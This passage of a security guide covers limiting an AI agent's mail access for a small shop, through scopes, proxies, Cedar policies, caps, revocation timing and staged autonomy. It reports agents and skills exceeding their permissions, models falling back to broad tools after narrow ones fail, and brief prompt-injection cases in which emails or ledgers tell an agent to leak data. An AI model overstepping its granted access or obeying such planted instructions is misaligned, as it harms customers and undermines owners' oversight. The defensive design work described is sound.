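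The last arrangement can be the most dangerous. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* warns that an app with its own token and administrator-approved "Mail.Send" permission can send mail as any user. An administrator can restrict such an app to the mailboxes of one security group. In Microsoft's example, the developer tests the restriction by requesting the subject of the latest email from different mailboxes. Only requests for mailboxes in the group should succeed. The shop should run the same test, using the owner's mailbox as the one outside the group.

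When an agent uses a person's account, it also becomes harder to tell from the records which of them acted. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. The survey's report page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), adds that agents often use human or shared identities and inherit their permissions. If a customer complains about a strange email from the owner's address, the owner needs to know whether an employee or the agent sent it.

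With Microsoft, the third row is the best choice for the shop. With Gmail, the simplest choice is probably the support account, as long as the connector is registered as its own app so that its requests can be told apart from the staff's. The shop also needs to read the conversation before saving a draft, to check that nobody has answered in the meantime, and "gmail.compose" doesn't allow that. A second, read-only token can go to the separate program that already copies messages to the agent, so that the connector that writes drafts can't read customers' mail.

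### How common is excess access?

Li, Tian and Jin compared the access that 62 apps in Google's Workspace Marketplace requested with what their functions seemed to need. Fifty of the apps, or 81%, requested too much, though the exact share is uncertain because the researchers inferred each app's needs from its description. Developers often had no narrower option. For example, a feature in Uber's app that collects travel plans from flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's email.

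Connectors for agents can also request more access than one owner needs, because their makers build them for many customers. Veryfront's Outlook connector requests eight permissions, including "Mail.Send" and one to edit calendars. An owner who installed it just for drafts would also let the agent send mail, even though Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. An old-style GitHub token that covers all of the user's projects gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write.

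Skills, which are ready-made bundles of instructions and code that extend an agent, can also do more than the user's task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, did so. One was supposed to chart a user's hours of focused work from local records, but it also told the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, along with details of the user's computer and command history. On 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, the detection tool scored about 95% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

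Some tools don't have a consent page. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers offering tools to agents over the internet. About 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or keys. Many of the others required no authentication to call their tools.

Surveys of companies also suggest that excess access is common, but security vendors ran or funded most of them. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports a survey in which 94% of respondents were nevertheless confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, commissioned by a company that sells agent security, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions.

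Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports an incident rate of 76% among organisations that gave their AI systems too much access, against 17% among those that limited it. Despite the headline, the survey can't show that the access caused the incidents, because companies that limit access are probably careful in other ways and may use AI for less risky work.

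### What MCP requires about scopes

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current version is dated July 28, separates requirements from recommendations. Authorization is optional, but a server that follows these rules must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass them on to another service. If the shop's connector is an MCP server, the token that lets the harness call it is therefore different from the token that gives access to Gmail, and someone who steals the first can't use it at Gmail directly.

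The rules on scopes are weaker. A server should state which scopes an operation needs, and the client (here, the harness that calls the server) should request only those. If the server doesn't state any, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but nothing guarantees it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes an attack that becomes worse when a server lists all its scopes and the client requests them all. The guidance keeps the fallback anyway, because a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, and leaves the decision to the authorization server and the person who reads the consent page.

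Access can also grow during use. If a call fails because the token lacks a scope, the server should name the missing scope, and a client acting for a user should normally request a new token covering the old scopes and the missing one. For the shop's first connection, the harness should instead treat a missing scope as a refusal and notify the owner, which the rules also allow. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in a customer's email could bring up a consent page, which the owner might approve just to keep the agent working.

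None of these rules covers the details of a call. As Silverlock points out, MCP's authorization doesn't define limits for each tool or argument, so the harness or the tool's server has to enforce them.

### Closing the gap in layers

The first layer is to give the model only one tool that writes. OpenWork Labs does this in its connector for Microsoft's mail service, as described in *Create an Outlook draft as the calling member*. The tool creates a draft and never sends it, even though its permission covers much more.

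Offering a model several tools and telling it to prefer the least powerful one may not be enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave models three narrow tools and three broad ones in each of 544 simulated tasks, and any of the six tools could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while a narrow one was still available. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

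The researchers then looked at what happened when the narrow tools failed temporarily, for example because of a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in 35 more after trying two, although the third would have worked as well. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little. The newer models that have replaced all of these may do better, but Gmail will still sometimes fail to respond, and the shop's agent shouldn't have a "send_email" tool to fall back on when that happens.

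The connector should also be limited to one mailbox, with the support address fixed in its settings so that the model can't specify another. This matters most for a Microsoft account with access to several shared mailboxes. If the agent later needs a second mailbox, the owner can set up a second connector with its own token.

A cap on the number of calls limits how many times a mistake can be repeated. The earlier trial assumed about twenty questions a day, so the harness might allow five drafts an hour and twenty a day. It should count every request it passes to Gmail, including those that seem to fail, since they may have saved a draft. The count also has to persist across restarts, or a crash would reset it to zero.

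The network layer also has to stay in place, but it now needs an opening for Gmail. An ordinary network rule can't distinguish saving a draft from sending one, because both requests go to the same Google server and encryption hides their contents. Silverlock notes that a network control can distinguish operations only where the traffic ends at a trusted point that can read it. The shop could use the proxy that adds the Gmail token, since it can read the complete request. The proxy would accept only requests to create a draft in the support mailbox.

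A proxy that allows only certain requests is the best available fix for Gmail's combined permission. It has to use a list of permitted requests, because a list of forbidden ones is easy to get wrong. For example, Google's page gives two addresses for sending an existing draft, and a rule that blocked one would miss the other. With Microsoft, the same proxy would refuse requests to delete messages. Only the proxy should hold the token, since anyone who has it can go around the proxy.

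### A policy for one draft

The layers so far control which operation the agent uses and how often, but a permitted draft can still go to the wrong person. A policy can check the arguments of each call. AgentCore, the set of AWS services with the log-only setting, uses the Cedar language for its policies. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example in which a user called "refund-agent" may process a refund only if the amount is below $500. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, so it denies everything else in this example. It also denies a call that one rule permits and another forbids.

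The shop can use the refund rule as a model. The connector's tool here takes one recipient as a text field:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopMail___create_draft",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-west-2:123456789012:gateway/shop-mail"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "delivery-agent" &&
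  context.input.to == context.input.address_on_order &&
  !(context.input has cc) &&
  !(context.input has bcc) &&
  context.input.body_length <= 1500
};
```

The first part specifies who may act, with which tool and through which gateway. The second part checks the arguments. The harness fills in "address_on_order" from the order system and "body_length" by counting the characters. It has to overwrite anything the model puts in these two fields, because otherwise the model could enter a low count for a long reply. Cedar can't do much of this itself. AWS lists no support for regular expressions, a common way to check patterns in text, or for comparing dates and times, so the harness also has to enforce office hours if the shop wants them.

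Checking the recipient's address against the one on the order is stricter than replying to whoever wrote. An email can name a separate address for replies, and Microsoft's page on draft replies tells developers to use it if there is one. The sender chooses that address, so a stranger could direct a reply about someone else's order to any address. Under the policy, an employee answers genuine customers who write from an address that doesn't match the order.

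| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 600-character draft to the address on the order | Allow | Every condition holds |
| The same draft to another address | Deny | The recipient doesn't match |
| The same draft with a blind copy | Deny | The call has a "bcc" field |
| A 5,000-character draft | Deny | The text is too long |
| A call to "send_email" | Deny | No rule permits it |
| The twenty-first draft of the day | Allow | The policy judges each call separately |

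The cap on calls has to be set elsewhere because of the gap shown in the last row. AWS's refund rule has the same gap, since an agent could issue ten refunds of $499 without breaking the rule. "Allow" also doesn't replace the owner's approval.

A small mistake in a name can disable a rule. AWS's overview joins the names of the target and the tool with two underscores, while AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* calls for three and then uses two in its own test calls. A rule with the wrong name matches nothing. The owner will quickly notice a broken "permit" rule because the agent can't work, but a broken "forbid" rule fails to block the call it was written for. AWS checks policies against the list of tools when a developer creates them, which may catch the error. Submitting the calls in the table is a more reliable check.

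AWS can also translate plain English into Cedar, which helps owners who don't program. But good rules are hard to write even in plain English. In Yan's study, people who set their own standing rules blocked less overreach than either other group. Someone other than the policy's author should therefore choose some of the test calls. A shop that doesn't use AWS can write the same conditions in a few lines of ordinary code, as long as the code rejects anything it doesn't recognise.

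### A credential for one task

Even with all these layers, the Gmail token stays valid between tasks, when the agent has nothing to do. In the Agent Access Model, Silverlock proposes creating a credential for each task that expires when the task ends. The model comes from Cloudflare, which sells network and computing services for this kind of control, and the paper contains no measurements of how well the model works.

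In Silverlock's main example, a finance team's agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night. When a run starts, software checks a predefined task template against the permissions of whoever started the run, then gives the agent only the access that both allow, for ten minutes. That access includes the report, the two ledgers, a way to contact the payment company's support, and permission to send a short message to the finance channel.

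The harness can remove permissions during the run. After the agent fetches the report, the harness closes the route to the payment company before it passes the text to the model. If the agent then follows a hidden instruction in one of the ledgers to attach the full account history to a support case, it has no route for sending it. The message to the finance channel can't leak the history either, because its fixed format contains totals and no free text. The shop can't use a fixed format this way, because its replies to customers have to contain free text.

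RFC 8693, a standard from 2020, covers part of this design. It describes how software can exchange one token for another that is valid for a narrower purpose. The new token can also record who is acting for whom. But software can get only the kinds of tokens that the issuing service offers, so an exchange can't produce a drafts-only token for Gmail if Google has no such scope.

RFC 9449, from 2023, is the standard behind the second key that Silverlock wants the harness to hold. The harness uses the key to produce a fresh proof of each request's method and address. If a mail service supported this, a proof for creating a draft wouldn't work for sending one, because the addresses differ. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the recipient and the text, so the harness still has to make sure it sends exactly the request that the policy and the owner approved.

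The shop's proxy can keep the Gmail token and give the harness a separate credential for each customer message, even if the mail service hasn't adopted either standard. That credential might allow one draft reply to that message, to one address, within ten minutes of the owner's approval. It would be narrower than anything Google or Microsoft offers, although the stored Gmail token would be as powerful as before.

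Parkinson and colleagues take a different approach, in which an agent can get more access during a task but has to pay for it from a budget. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier raises the price as the agent gets closer to having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If the agent has a fraction f of them, the multiplier is:

```
1 / (1 − f)

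one of three:   1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5
two of three:   1 / (1 − 2/3) = 3
all three:      refused
```

The agent keeps a property for the whole session, even after it gives up the access, because it may remember what it read. Applied strictly, this rule would block the shop's draft, since the agent has already read a stranger's email and a customer's order. The researchers present the idea as a research agenda and haven't tested it. It would suit an agent whose tasks vary a lot, but the shop's agent has only one.

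### Calculating the blast radius

The owner can estimate how much these limits help by multiplying the calls per hour, the hours until someone or something stops the agent, and the harm per call. Suppose the shop had connected a general mail tool without limits. At 11 pm the agent starts sending one false delivery promise a minute, and the owner notices at 7 am. If each email costs the shop perhaps $5 in apologies and vouchers, the total is 60 × 8 × $5, or about $2,400.

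Under these limits, the agent can save only five drafts an hour, and the daily cap stops it after four hours even if the owner is asleep. Deleting a bad draft costs about 50 cents of an employee's time.

```
Before:  60 calls per hour × 8 hours × $5.00 = $2,400
After:    5 calls per hour × 4 hours × $0.50 =    $10
```

The dollar amounts are guesses. The total falls because the cap reduces calls from 480 to 20, and because creating drafts instead of sending emails cuts the cost of each mistake by 90%. The lower total assumes that employees catch every bad draft. If they miss 40%, eight customers get a wrong reply, and the total rises to $46.

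Both limits depend on the agent going through the harness and the proxy. Someone who steals the Gmail access token can send email directly. At the same rate of one a minute, they would do $300 of damage before the token expired after an hour, and they would probably send faster. If they also steal the refresh token and whatever the connector uses to identify itself to Google, they can keep sending until someone notices and revokes the access. This is a good reason to run the first session without a refresh token.

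The formula doesn't work well for private data, because most of the harm can happen in the first few calls. Someone with a token that reads the support mailbox could copy years of customers' messages in minutes, and a cap on drafts wouldn't prevent this. The owner should estimate this risk separately by counting the customers whose messages each token can access. Gmail's read-only token gives access to all customers' messages, while its token for drafts gives access to almost none. Moving older conversations to an archive account before connecting the agent would reduce the number of customers exposed, and the agent rarely needs those conversations to answer questions about current parcels.

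## What happens once the connection is live?

The shop now has a token for its support mailbox and a proxy that accepts only requests to create drafts, and the owner approves each request. The first live session needs only one draft, which the owner follows from approval to the mailbox and back before allowing a second.

### The first draft

The owner should pick a quiet morning when an employee can watch the mailbox. The first message can come from the owner's private address and ask about a test order, so that a badly wrong reply would reach nobody else. The owner also lowers the harness's cap from twenty drafts a day to one. The session then goes like this:

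1. The proxy confirms that its token opens the support mailbox.
2. The agent looks up the test order and requests a draft. The owner compares the text with the order and approves it.
3. The harness checks that nobody has answered in the meantime, writes "sending" in its log and passes the request to the proxy.
4. Gmail saves the draft and returns its ID.
5. The separate program with the read-only token fetches the draft by that ID. The harness can't fetch it through the proxy, which accepts only new drafts.
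6. The harness compares the saved draft with the intent that the owner approved.
7. The owner compares the harness's log with the mail service's own records.

Gmail adds an ID, a date and some formatting to the draft, so a hash of the stored message won't match the hash of the intent. The harness has to extract the recipients, subject and body, convert them to the same standard form as the intent, and compare each field. It should also check that the Cc and Bcc fields are empty and that the draft is in the right conversation. Because the Gmail token can send mail as well as save drafts, the harness should also check that the sent folder contains nothing from the agent. If anything differs, the harness raises an alarm and refuses further drafts. An employee who edits the draft within seconds would set off a false alarm, so staff should leave the first draft alone.

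The last step is reconciliation, which means matching every entry in each log with an entry in the other. Draft IDs are better for this than timestamps because the two systems' clocks may differ.

| Harness log | Mail service | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | The same draft | Everything worked | Continue |
| Saved | No draft | An employee sent or deleted it, or the log is wrong | Ask the staff and check the sent folder |
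| No result | A matching draft | Gmail's reply got lost | Record the draft and don't retry |
| Refused | A matching draft | The harness carried out a request it had refused | Shut down the connection |
| No entry | A draft from the agent's app | Someone or something went around the harness | Shut down the connection |

To find the case in the last row, the owner has to start from the mail service's records, because looking up each harness entry in the mailbox will never reveal it. If the service doesn't log drafts, the owner can at least go through the drafts and sent messages in the mailbox.

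After a clean first draft, the owner can release a few more one at a time, this time for real customers, and then restore the normal cap. Reconciliation should continue daily. Checking twenty drafts by hand takes a few minutes, or a short script can do it.

### A request that times out

Suppose the harness sends a request to save the second draft at 10:20 and has no reply thirty seconds later. It can't determine whether the request never reached Gmail, Gmail rejected it, or Gmail saved the draft but lost the connection before returning the ID.

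If the harness assumes failure and tries again, the conversation may end up with two drafts, and a customer may get two replies. With a refund, the shop might pay twice. If the harness assumes success, the customer may get no reply at all. It therefore needs a third status besides "saved" and "refused":

```
save_log(intent, "sending")
reply = send(request)              # one attempt only

if reply has a draft ID:           status = "saved"
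else if reply is a clear refusal:  status = "refused"
else:                              status = "unknown"

if status is "unknown":
    block new drafts in this conversation
    wait one minute
    if a draft matches the intent: status = "saved"
    else:                          alert a person

save_log(intent, status)
```

The harness writes the first log entry before it sends anything. If it crashes halfway through, the entry without a result shows that someone has to check the mailbox. The comment "one attempt only" matters because many software libraries retry failed network requests automatically. The developer has to turn off these retries in both the harness and the proxy for requests that change something.

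The search is easier because the recheck before sending confirmed that the conversation had no drafts. Any draft there a minute later came from this request or from an employee, and its text will usually show which.

Finding no draft is weaker evidence, because a slow request may still arrive or an employee may already have sent or deleted the draft. The harness therefore alerts a person instead of trying again. If that person concludes that Gmail never saved the draft, the owner approves it again, since the first attempt used up the approval.

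The harness should also tell the agent that the outcome is unknown and that staff will check, and then end the run. If the agent receives only "error", it might reword the reply and request another draft, which the harness would treat as a new request.

### Idempotency keys

Retrying is safe for idempotent operations, such as adding the label "answered" to a message, but not for saving a draft.

Some services, especially those that handle payments, solve this with an idempotency key. The harness generates a unique key before its first attempt and sends it with the request. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action. After a timeout, the harness can resend the request with the same key as often as necessary.

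A few mistakes can defeat the key:

- The harness makes up a new key for each attempt, so the service treats every retry as a new request.
- The agent asks for the same refund in a second tool call, and the harness gives that call its own key. Tying the key to the order and the reason for the refund prevents this.
- The harness retries after the service has forgotten the key. Services often keep keys for a limited time, so the developer has to look up how long.
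- The harness changes the amount and reuses the key. A careful service rejects the request, but a careless one may return the old result.

The harness checks the nonce in the owner's approval so that it releases a request only once, while the service checks the idempotency key so that it acts only once, even if the request arrives several times. The nonce can't show whether the first request reached the service.

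Gmail's draft tool has no field for such a key, so the shop has to rely on the search described above. The proxy could accept keys of its own, which would stop the harness from sending a request twice. But if the connection between the proxy and Gmail fails, the proxy won't have a record of the outcome either.

### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an action restores the earlier state, while compensating for it means taking a second action to make up for the first. Deleting an unread draft undoes its creation. If the agent has emailed a customer the wrong delivery date, the shop can only compensate, for example by sending a correction. The customer then has two emails and may already have stayed home on the wrong day.

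Compensation can go wrong in the same ways as the original action. A correction can contain another mistake, and a request to reverse a refund can time out. Each compensating action therefore needs its own intent, approval and receipt. A person should write the correction, because the agent may still have whatever problem caused the first mistake. If the agent has sent several wrong emails, the owner should stop the agent before correcting any of them.

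Deleting a draft to undo the agent's action will destroy an employee's work if an employee has rewritten it in the meantime. Whoever deletes a draft should first compare it with the text in the receipt and keep a copy if anyone needs to investigate. At the shop, staff delete bad drafts by hand because the proxy blocks deletions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude judged the calls with little information about the systems around them. The shop would be an exception if its agent started sending replies, since nearly every run would end in an irreversible action.

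### Emergency shutdown

The harness-level stop button comes first in an emergency because the shop controls it and it works immediately. But it can't stop someone who has stolen the token, so a full shutdown has more steps:

1. Press stop.
2. Turn off the proxy, which cuts the connector off from the mail service even if the harness is faulty.
3. Revoke the token with Google or Microsoft.
4. Empty every queue that might still hold a request.
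5. Reconcile the logs, and keep checking the mailbox until the token can no longer work.

The last step is necessary because access often continues after it has been revoked. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to tell a provider to cancel a token. Under the standard, cancellation should take effect immediately, but the change may reach some servers later than others. Providers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but the ability to cancel access tokens is only recommended. An access token may therefore keep working after the owner has cancelled the refresh token behind it.

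The provider may also report success while the real token still works. Under the standard, it returns the success code 200 even if the token in the request is invalid, such as when a script sends the wrong string. After a 503 error, the script must assume that the token still exists.

### How long access lasts after revocation

Microsoft tells administrators to respond to an emergency by disabling the account, revoking its refresh tokens and disabling its devices. The account then can't get new tokens, but an ordinary access token already issued still works until it expires, by default after an hour. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), written by security researchers at the company ERNW, says access can continue for up to 90 minutes.

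Ordinary Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) says this of all Microsoft 365 access tokens, but Microsoft has a partial workaround called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its refresh tokens, Microsoft's login service notifies the mail service, which then refuses the account's access tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft says this should happen in near real time but can take up to 15 minutes.

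| Credential | What the provider states | What outside researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Microsoft access token | Works until it expires, by default after 1 hour | Up to 90 minutes |
| Exchange Online token with continuous evaluation | Near real time, at most about 15 minutes | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph token with continuous evaluation | The same | A few seconds to several minutes |
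| Google API key | Stops working once deleted | About 8 to 23 minutes |
| Google service account key | No figure | About 5 seconds |

The researchers at ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so their figures are indications rather than limits.

Continuous evaluation protects a token only if the app asks for it when requesting the token, and the developer of the shop's connector has to set this up. A thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead. Continuous evaluation can also make a token last up to 28 hours instead of about one. A shop that plans its first session without a refresh token so that access ends after an hour should check the expiry time of the token it receives. Insinuator found that setting any sign-in frequency brings the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes.

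One control, restricting access to certain network addresses, worked instantly in every test. Microsoft's services immediately refuse a token that supports continuous evaluation if it arrives from an address the administrator hasn't allowed. The shop could allow only the proxy's address. This wouldn't stop its own agent, but it would make such a token much less useful to a thief.

Removing the agent from a group isn't a good way to stop it in an emergency, because Microsoft warns that changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect. Disabling the agent's account is quicker, but if staff share that account, they lose their email too. Exchange Online typically takes another 35 to 40 minutes to restore it after someone re-enables the account. This is another reason to give the agent its own account where possible.

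The Google figures come from Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (2026). In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second. The last successful request came a median of about 16 minutes after deletion. Requests failed intermittently before access ended. One minute after deletion, 79% still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Google first closed the report as "won't fix" but reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

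Leon didn't test the kind of token that the shop's connector uses for Gmail, so the shop has to measure the revocation delay itself. The owner can revoke a token for the spare mailbox, then use it to send a harmless request every ten seconds. The requests should continue for several minutes after the first refusal, because another server may still accept the token. Repeating the test a few times gives the owner a rough idea of how long to watch the real mailbox after a shutdown. The blast-radius estimate should also include the delay. If a thief sends one false email a minute at a cost of $5 each, a 15-minute delay adds $75.

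### Queued actions

A request can also remain in a queue after a shutdown. The harness may hold drafts that the owner has already approved, and the proxy may hold requests that it accepted while Gmail was slow. If the shop copied GitHub's design, in which a separate process carries out the agent's requests after the run, that process has its own queue.

When an agent's permissions shrink, Silverlock lets harnesses either cancel work from before the change or drain it, which means letting it finish. In an emergency, the owner should cancel it. Pausing the queue is risky because the requests may go out when someone restarts the system days later, long after the parcels have arrived.

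The shop should practise the whole shutdown on the spare mailbox before the first live session, with an approved draft waiting in each queue. The owner writes down when they pressed stop and when the mail service accepted its last request. After a restart, no old draft should appear.

### Widening access one step at a time

If the first weeks go well, the owner will want the agent to do more. Its access can grow in four ways:

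| What grows | Example | New problem to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Forty drafts a day instead of twenty | Staff stop reading drafts carefully |
| Accounts | A second mailbox for returns | Unfamiliar questions, or replies in the wrong mailbox |
| Actions | Adding labels | Messages drop out of the staff's queue |
| Freedom from approval | Saving drafts without asking | Staff see mistakes that the owner used to catch |

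Suppose the owner doubles the volume, adds labels and stops approving drafts in the same week. Two customers then complain that nobody answered them. The agent may have labelled their messages "answered" by mistake, the staff may have fallen behind on the extra drafts, or the agent may have written poor replies that staff deleted and the owner would have rejected. Even if the owner finds the explanation for these two cases in the log, they can't be sure which change to reverse, so the safe response is to reverse all three.

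If the owner had made only one change, they would suspect it first. Something else could still have caused the complaints, such as a carrier strike that started the same week. The owner can check by reversing the change and seeing whether the complaints stop. Some problems also appear only when changes are combined. Staff may carefully read twenty unapproved drafts, or forty that the owner has already checked, but not forty unapproved ones. If the owner makes the changes separately, they can at least see when the trouble starts.

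A sensible order for the shop is to raise the volume first, then stop approving drafts, then add labels, and finally allow sending email, with approval for every message. At twenty messages a day, it takes three days to reach the 60 clean runs suggested earlier for drafting without approval, and a month to reach the 600 suggested for replying without review.

### How people extend an agent's autonomy

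People often decide by intuition when to widen an agent's access. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a Brazilian software company that has an approval mode, in which a developer confirms every file edit and command, and an autonomous mode. Reading files never needs approval, because confirming each read would have slowed people down too much. Developers typically started in approval mode to see how the agent behaved and switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew, without being told when to switch.

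The report presents approval as a temporary step that helped developers adopt the agent. It gives no data on how many switched, how long they took or whether mistakes increased afterwards. Unlike the shop's customers, developers usually see the agent's work themselves and can often restore an earlier version. Pinto and colleagues leave open whether software could adjust the amount of oversight to the difficulty of the task, the agent's record and how easily someone can reverse the action.

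Anthropic measured the same habit among Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

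This may be partly right, but other explanations also fit the numbers. The product required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. People who had bad experiences probably stopped using it before their 750th session. Anthropic has since made automatic review the default, so new users may no longer start with manual approval. Stepping in also requires someone to be watching, and nobody at the shop is doing that at 3 am.

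Harder tasks sometimes get less human supervision. In the same data, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks among Anthropic's other customers had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Approving each action becomes less practical as a task gets longer. The shop's agent has a short task, so length isn't a reason to drop approvals.

This suggests that the owner will eventually feel ready to drop approvals, whatever the log contains. It doesn't show that the users who gave their agents more freedom were right to do so. Writing down the conditions for dropping approvals beforehand helps the owner separate the feeling of being ready from the evidence.

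### Reviewing what the agent may do

Zhao and colleagues, who reviewed agents for online services, propose six questions to answer before giving an agent more authority. They can be adapted to a shop that wants to drop approval for drafts:

| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| What information, from what time, supports each claim? | The order's delivery date, looked up during the same run |
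| Which tools can the agent call? | The order lookup and "create_draft" |
| Which calls change something? | Only "create_draft" |
| How does the agent show that it is unsure? | It passes the message to staff with a reason |
| What confirms that an action worked, and what triggers its reversal? | The harness reads the draft back, and staff delete it if anything differs |
| What is the most realistic test that supports this step? | The shadow-mode trial and the live drafts so far |

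The researchers want the answers to be machine-readable where possible, because permissions and tools change more often than prompts. The harness could compare the tools listed in the review with the tools it actually offers and start only if they match.

A review should also look for access the agent no longer needs. In Silverlock's Agent Access Model, the Grant Review Loop uses the activity log to find permissions that are too broad or too narrow. It proposes removing a permission if the agent hasn't used it across many successful runs. It proposes granting access if the same request is repeatedly refused in failed work, and both the task's definition and the data's owner support the request. A person decides, and any change applies only to later tasks.

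For example, the shop's policy refuses drafts to any address that isn't on the order. The log might show thirty refusals in a month. Most may come from customers who ordered with a work address and wrote from a private one, which would be a reason to let customers register a second address. But the refusals could also come from one stranger who keeps asking about other people's parcels. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, so the owner has to read the messages as well as count the refusals.

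A permission may be necessary even if the agent has not used it. The search for a matching draft runs only after a timeout, so a month might pass without one. If the owner then removed the read access it needs, someone would have to open the mailbox after the next timeout to check whether a draft exists.

### When to return to log-only mode

Zhao and colleagues recommend returning an agent to shadow mode when it takes more unsupported actions or when the coverage of the logs changes, and keeping it there until new tests justify live access again. At the shop, an unsupported action might be a draft that gives a delivery date no order lookup returned.

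| Reason to go back | What may have changed | What the agent needs before going live again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or prompt | It may fail on messages that the old version handled | A replay of past mistakes and a new shadow-mode trial |
| A new tool definition or connector | The agent may fill in fields differently, or a check may miss a new field | The harness tests, then a new trial |
| Missing log entries | Nobody knows what the agent did | A repaired log and a full reconciliation |
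| More unsupported actions | The agent, the messages or the order system | An explanation and a test of the fix |
| A draft without a valid approval | The harness no longer controls the agent | All the checks from before the first credential |

Few studies measure how often agents fail after an update. In one comparison, by Milletarì and Kundu, a retrained model improved on average but seemed to get worse at some tasks. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent's tools can change even when the model name and benchmark stay the same. Like Qi and colleagues, they recommend replaying past failures after every update. Zup puts new tools, prompts and safety settings through development and staging environments before they reach users.

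The harness can detect many of these changes if its check of the tool definitions also covers the model's version and the prompt. If any of them differ from what the owner last approved, the harness uses the substitute connector. A provider might change a model without changing its version number, so the shop can also run a small fixed set of test messages every morning and look for unusual drafts.

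Unsupported actions need a numerical limit, or the owner will argue about each rise. If two drafts in a hundred are normally unsupported, six or more in the next hundred would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so six is a reasonable limit for ordinary mistakes. But a single draft with another customer's address should be enough to stop the agent.

Going back doesn't have to interrupt the service. If the old model is still available, it can stay live while the new one processes copies of the same messages in shadow mode. If the shop has to withdraw its only version, staff can answer customers themselves, provided they still know how. An occasional day without the agent would keep them in practice.

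### The cost of waiting

Slow promotion has drawbacks too. The owner spends time on approvals, employees read drafts that are nearly always right, and customers who write at night wait until morning. Pinto and colleagues also found that approvals added delay and friction.

Anthropic argues that people give current agents less freedom than the agents could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the better results. Still, models have improved further since then, and an owner who never reconsiders an old limit may be keeping checks that no longer catch many errors.

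The shop can make a rough comparison for its riskiest step, sending replies without review. Suppose reading a draft costs 50 cents of an employee's time and a wrong delivery date costs $5, as in the earlier estimate. Reading pays for itself only if more than one draft in ten is wrong:

```
$0.50 / $5 = 10%
```

If 3% of drafts have the wrong date, the shop spends $10 a day reading twenty drafts to avoid about $3 of harm. If ordinary mistakes were the only concern, it should stop reviewing fairly soon.

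Severe mistakes change the result. Suppose a reply that reveals another customer's address costs the shop $2,000 in time, compensation and lost trust. Reading every draft is then worthwhile if this happens more than once in 4,000 replies:

```
$0.50 / $2,000 = 0.025%
```

Showing that the rate is lower would take about 12,000 clean runs, or 600 days at twenty messages a day. These amounts are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the employee catches every mistake. But they show why a clean month can justify no longer having the owner approve drafts, yet provides little support for letting the agent send email.

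Instead of waiting 600 days, the shop can make severe mistakes harder. The harness could answer the most common question with a fixed template, filling in the delivery date and tracking link from the sender's own order. The agent would only decide whether the template fits the question, and all other replies would remain drafts. The agent could still send the template to someone who asked about something else, but it couldn't promise a refund or add its own text.
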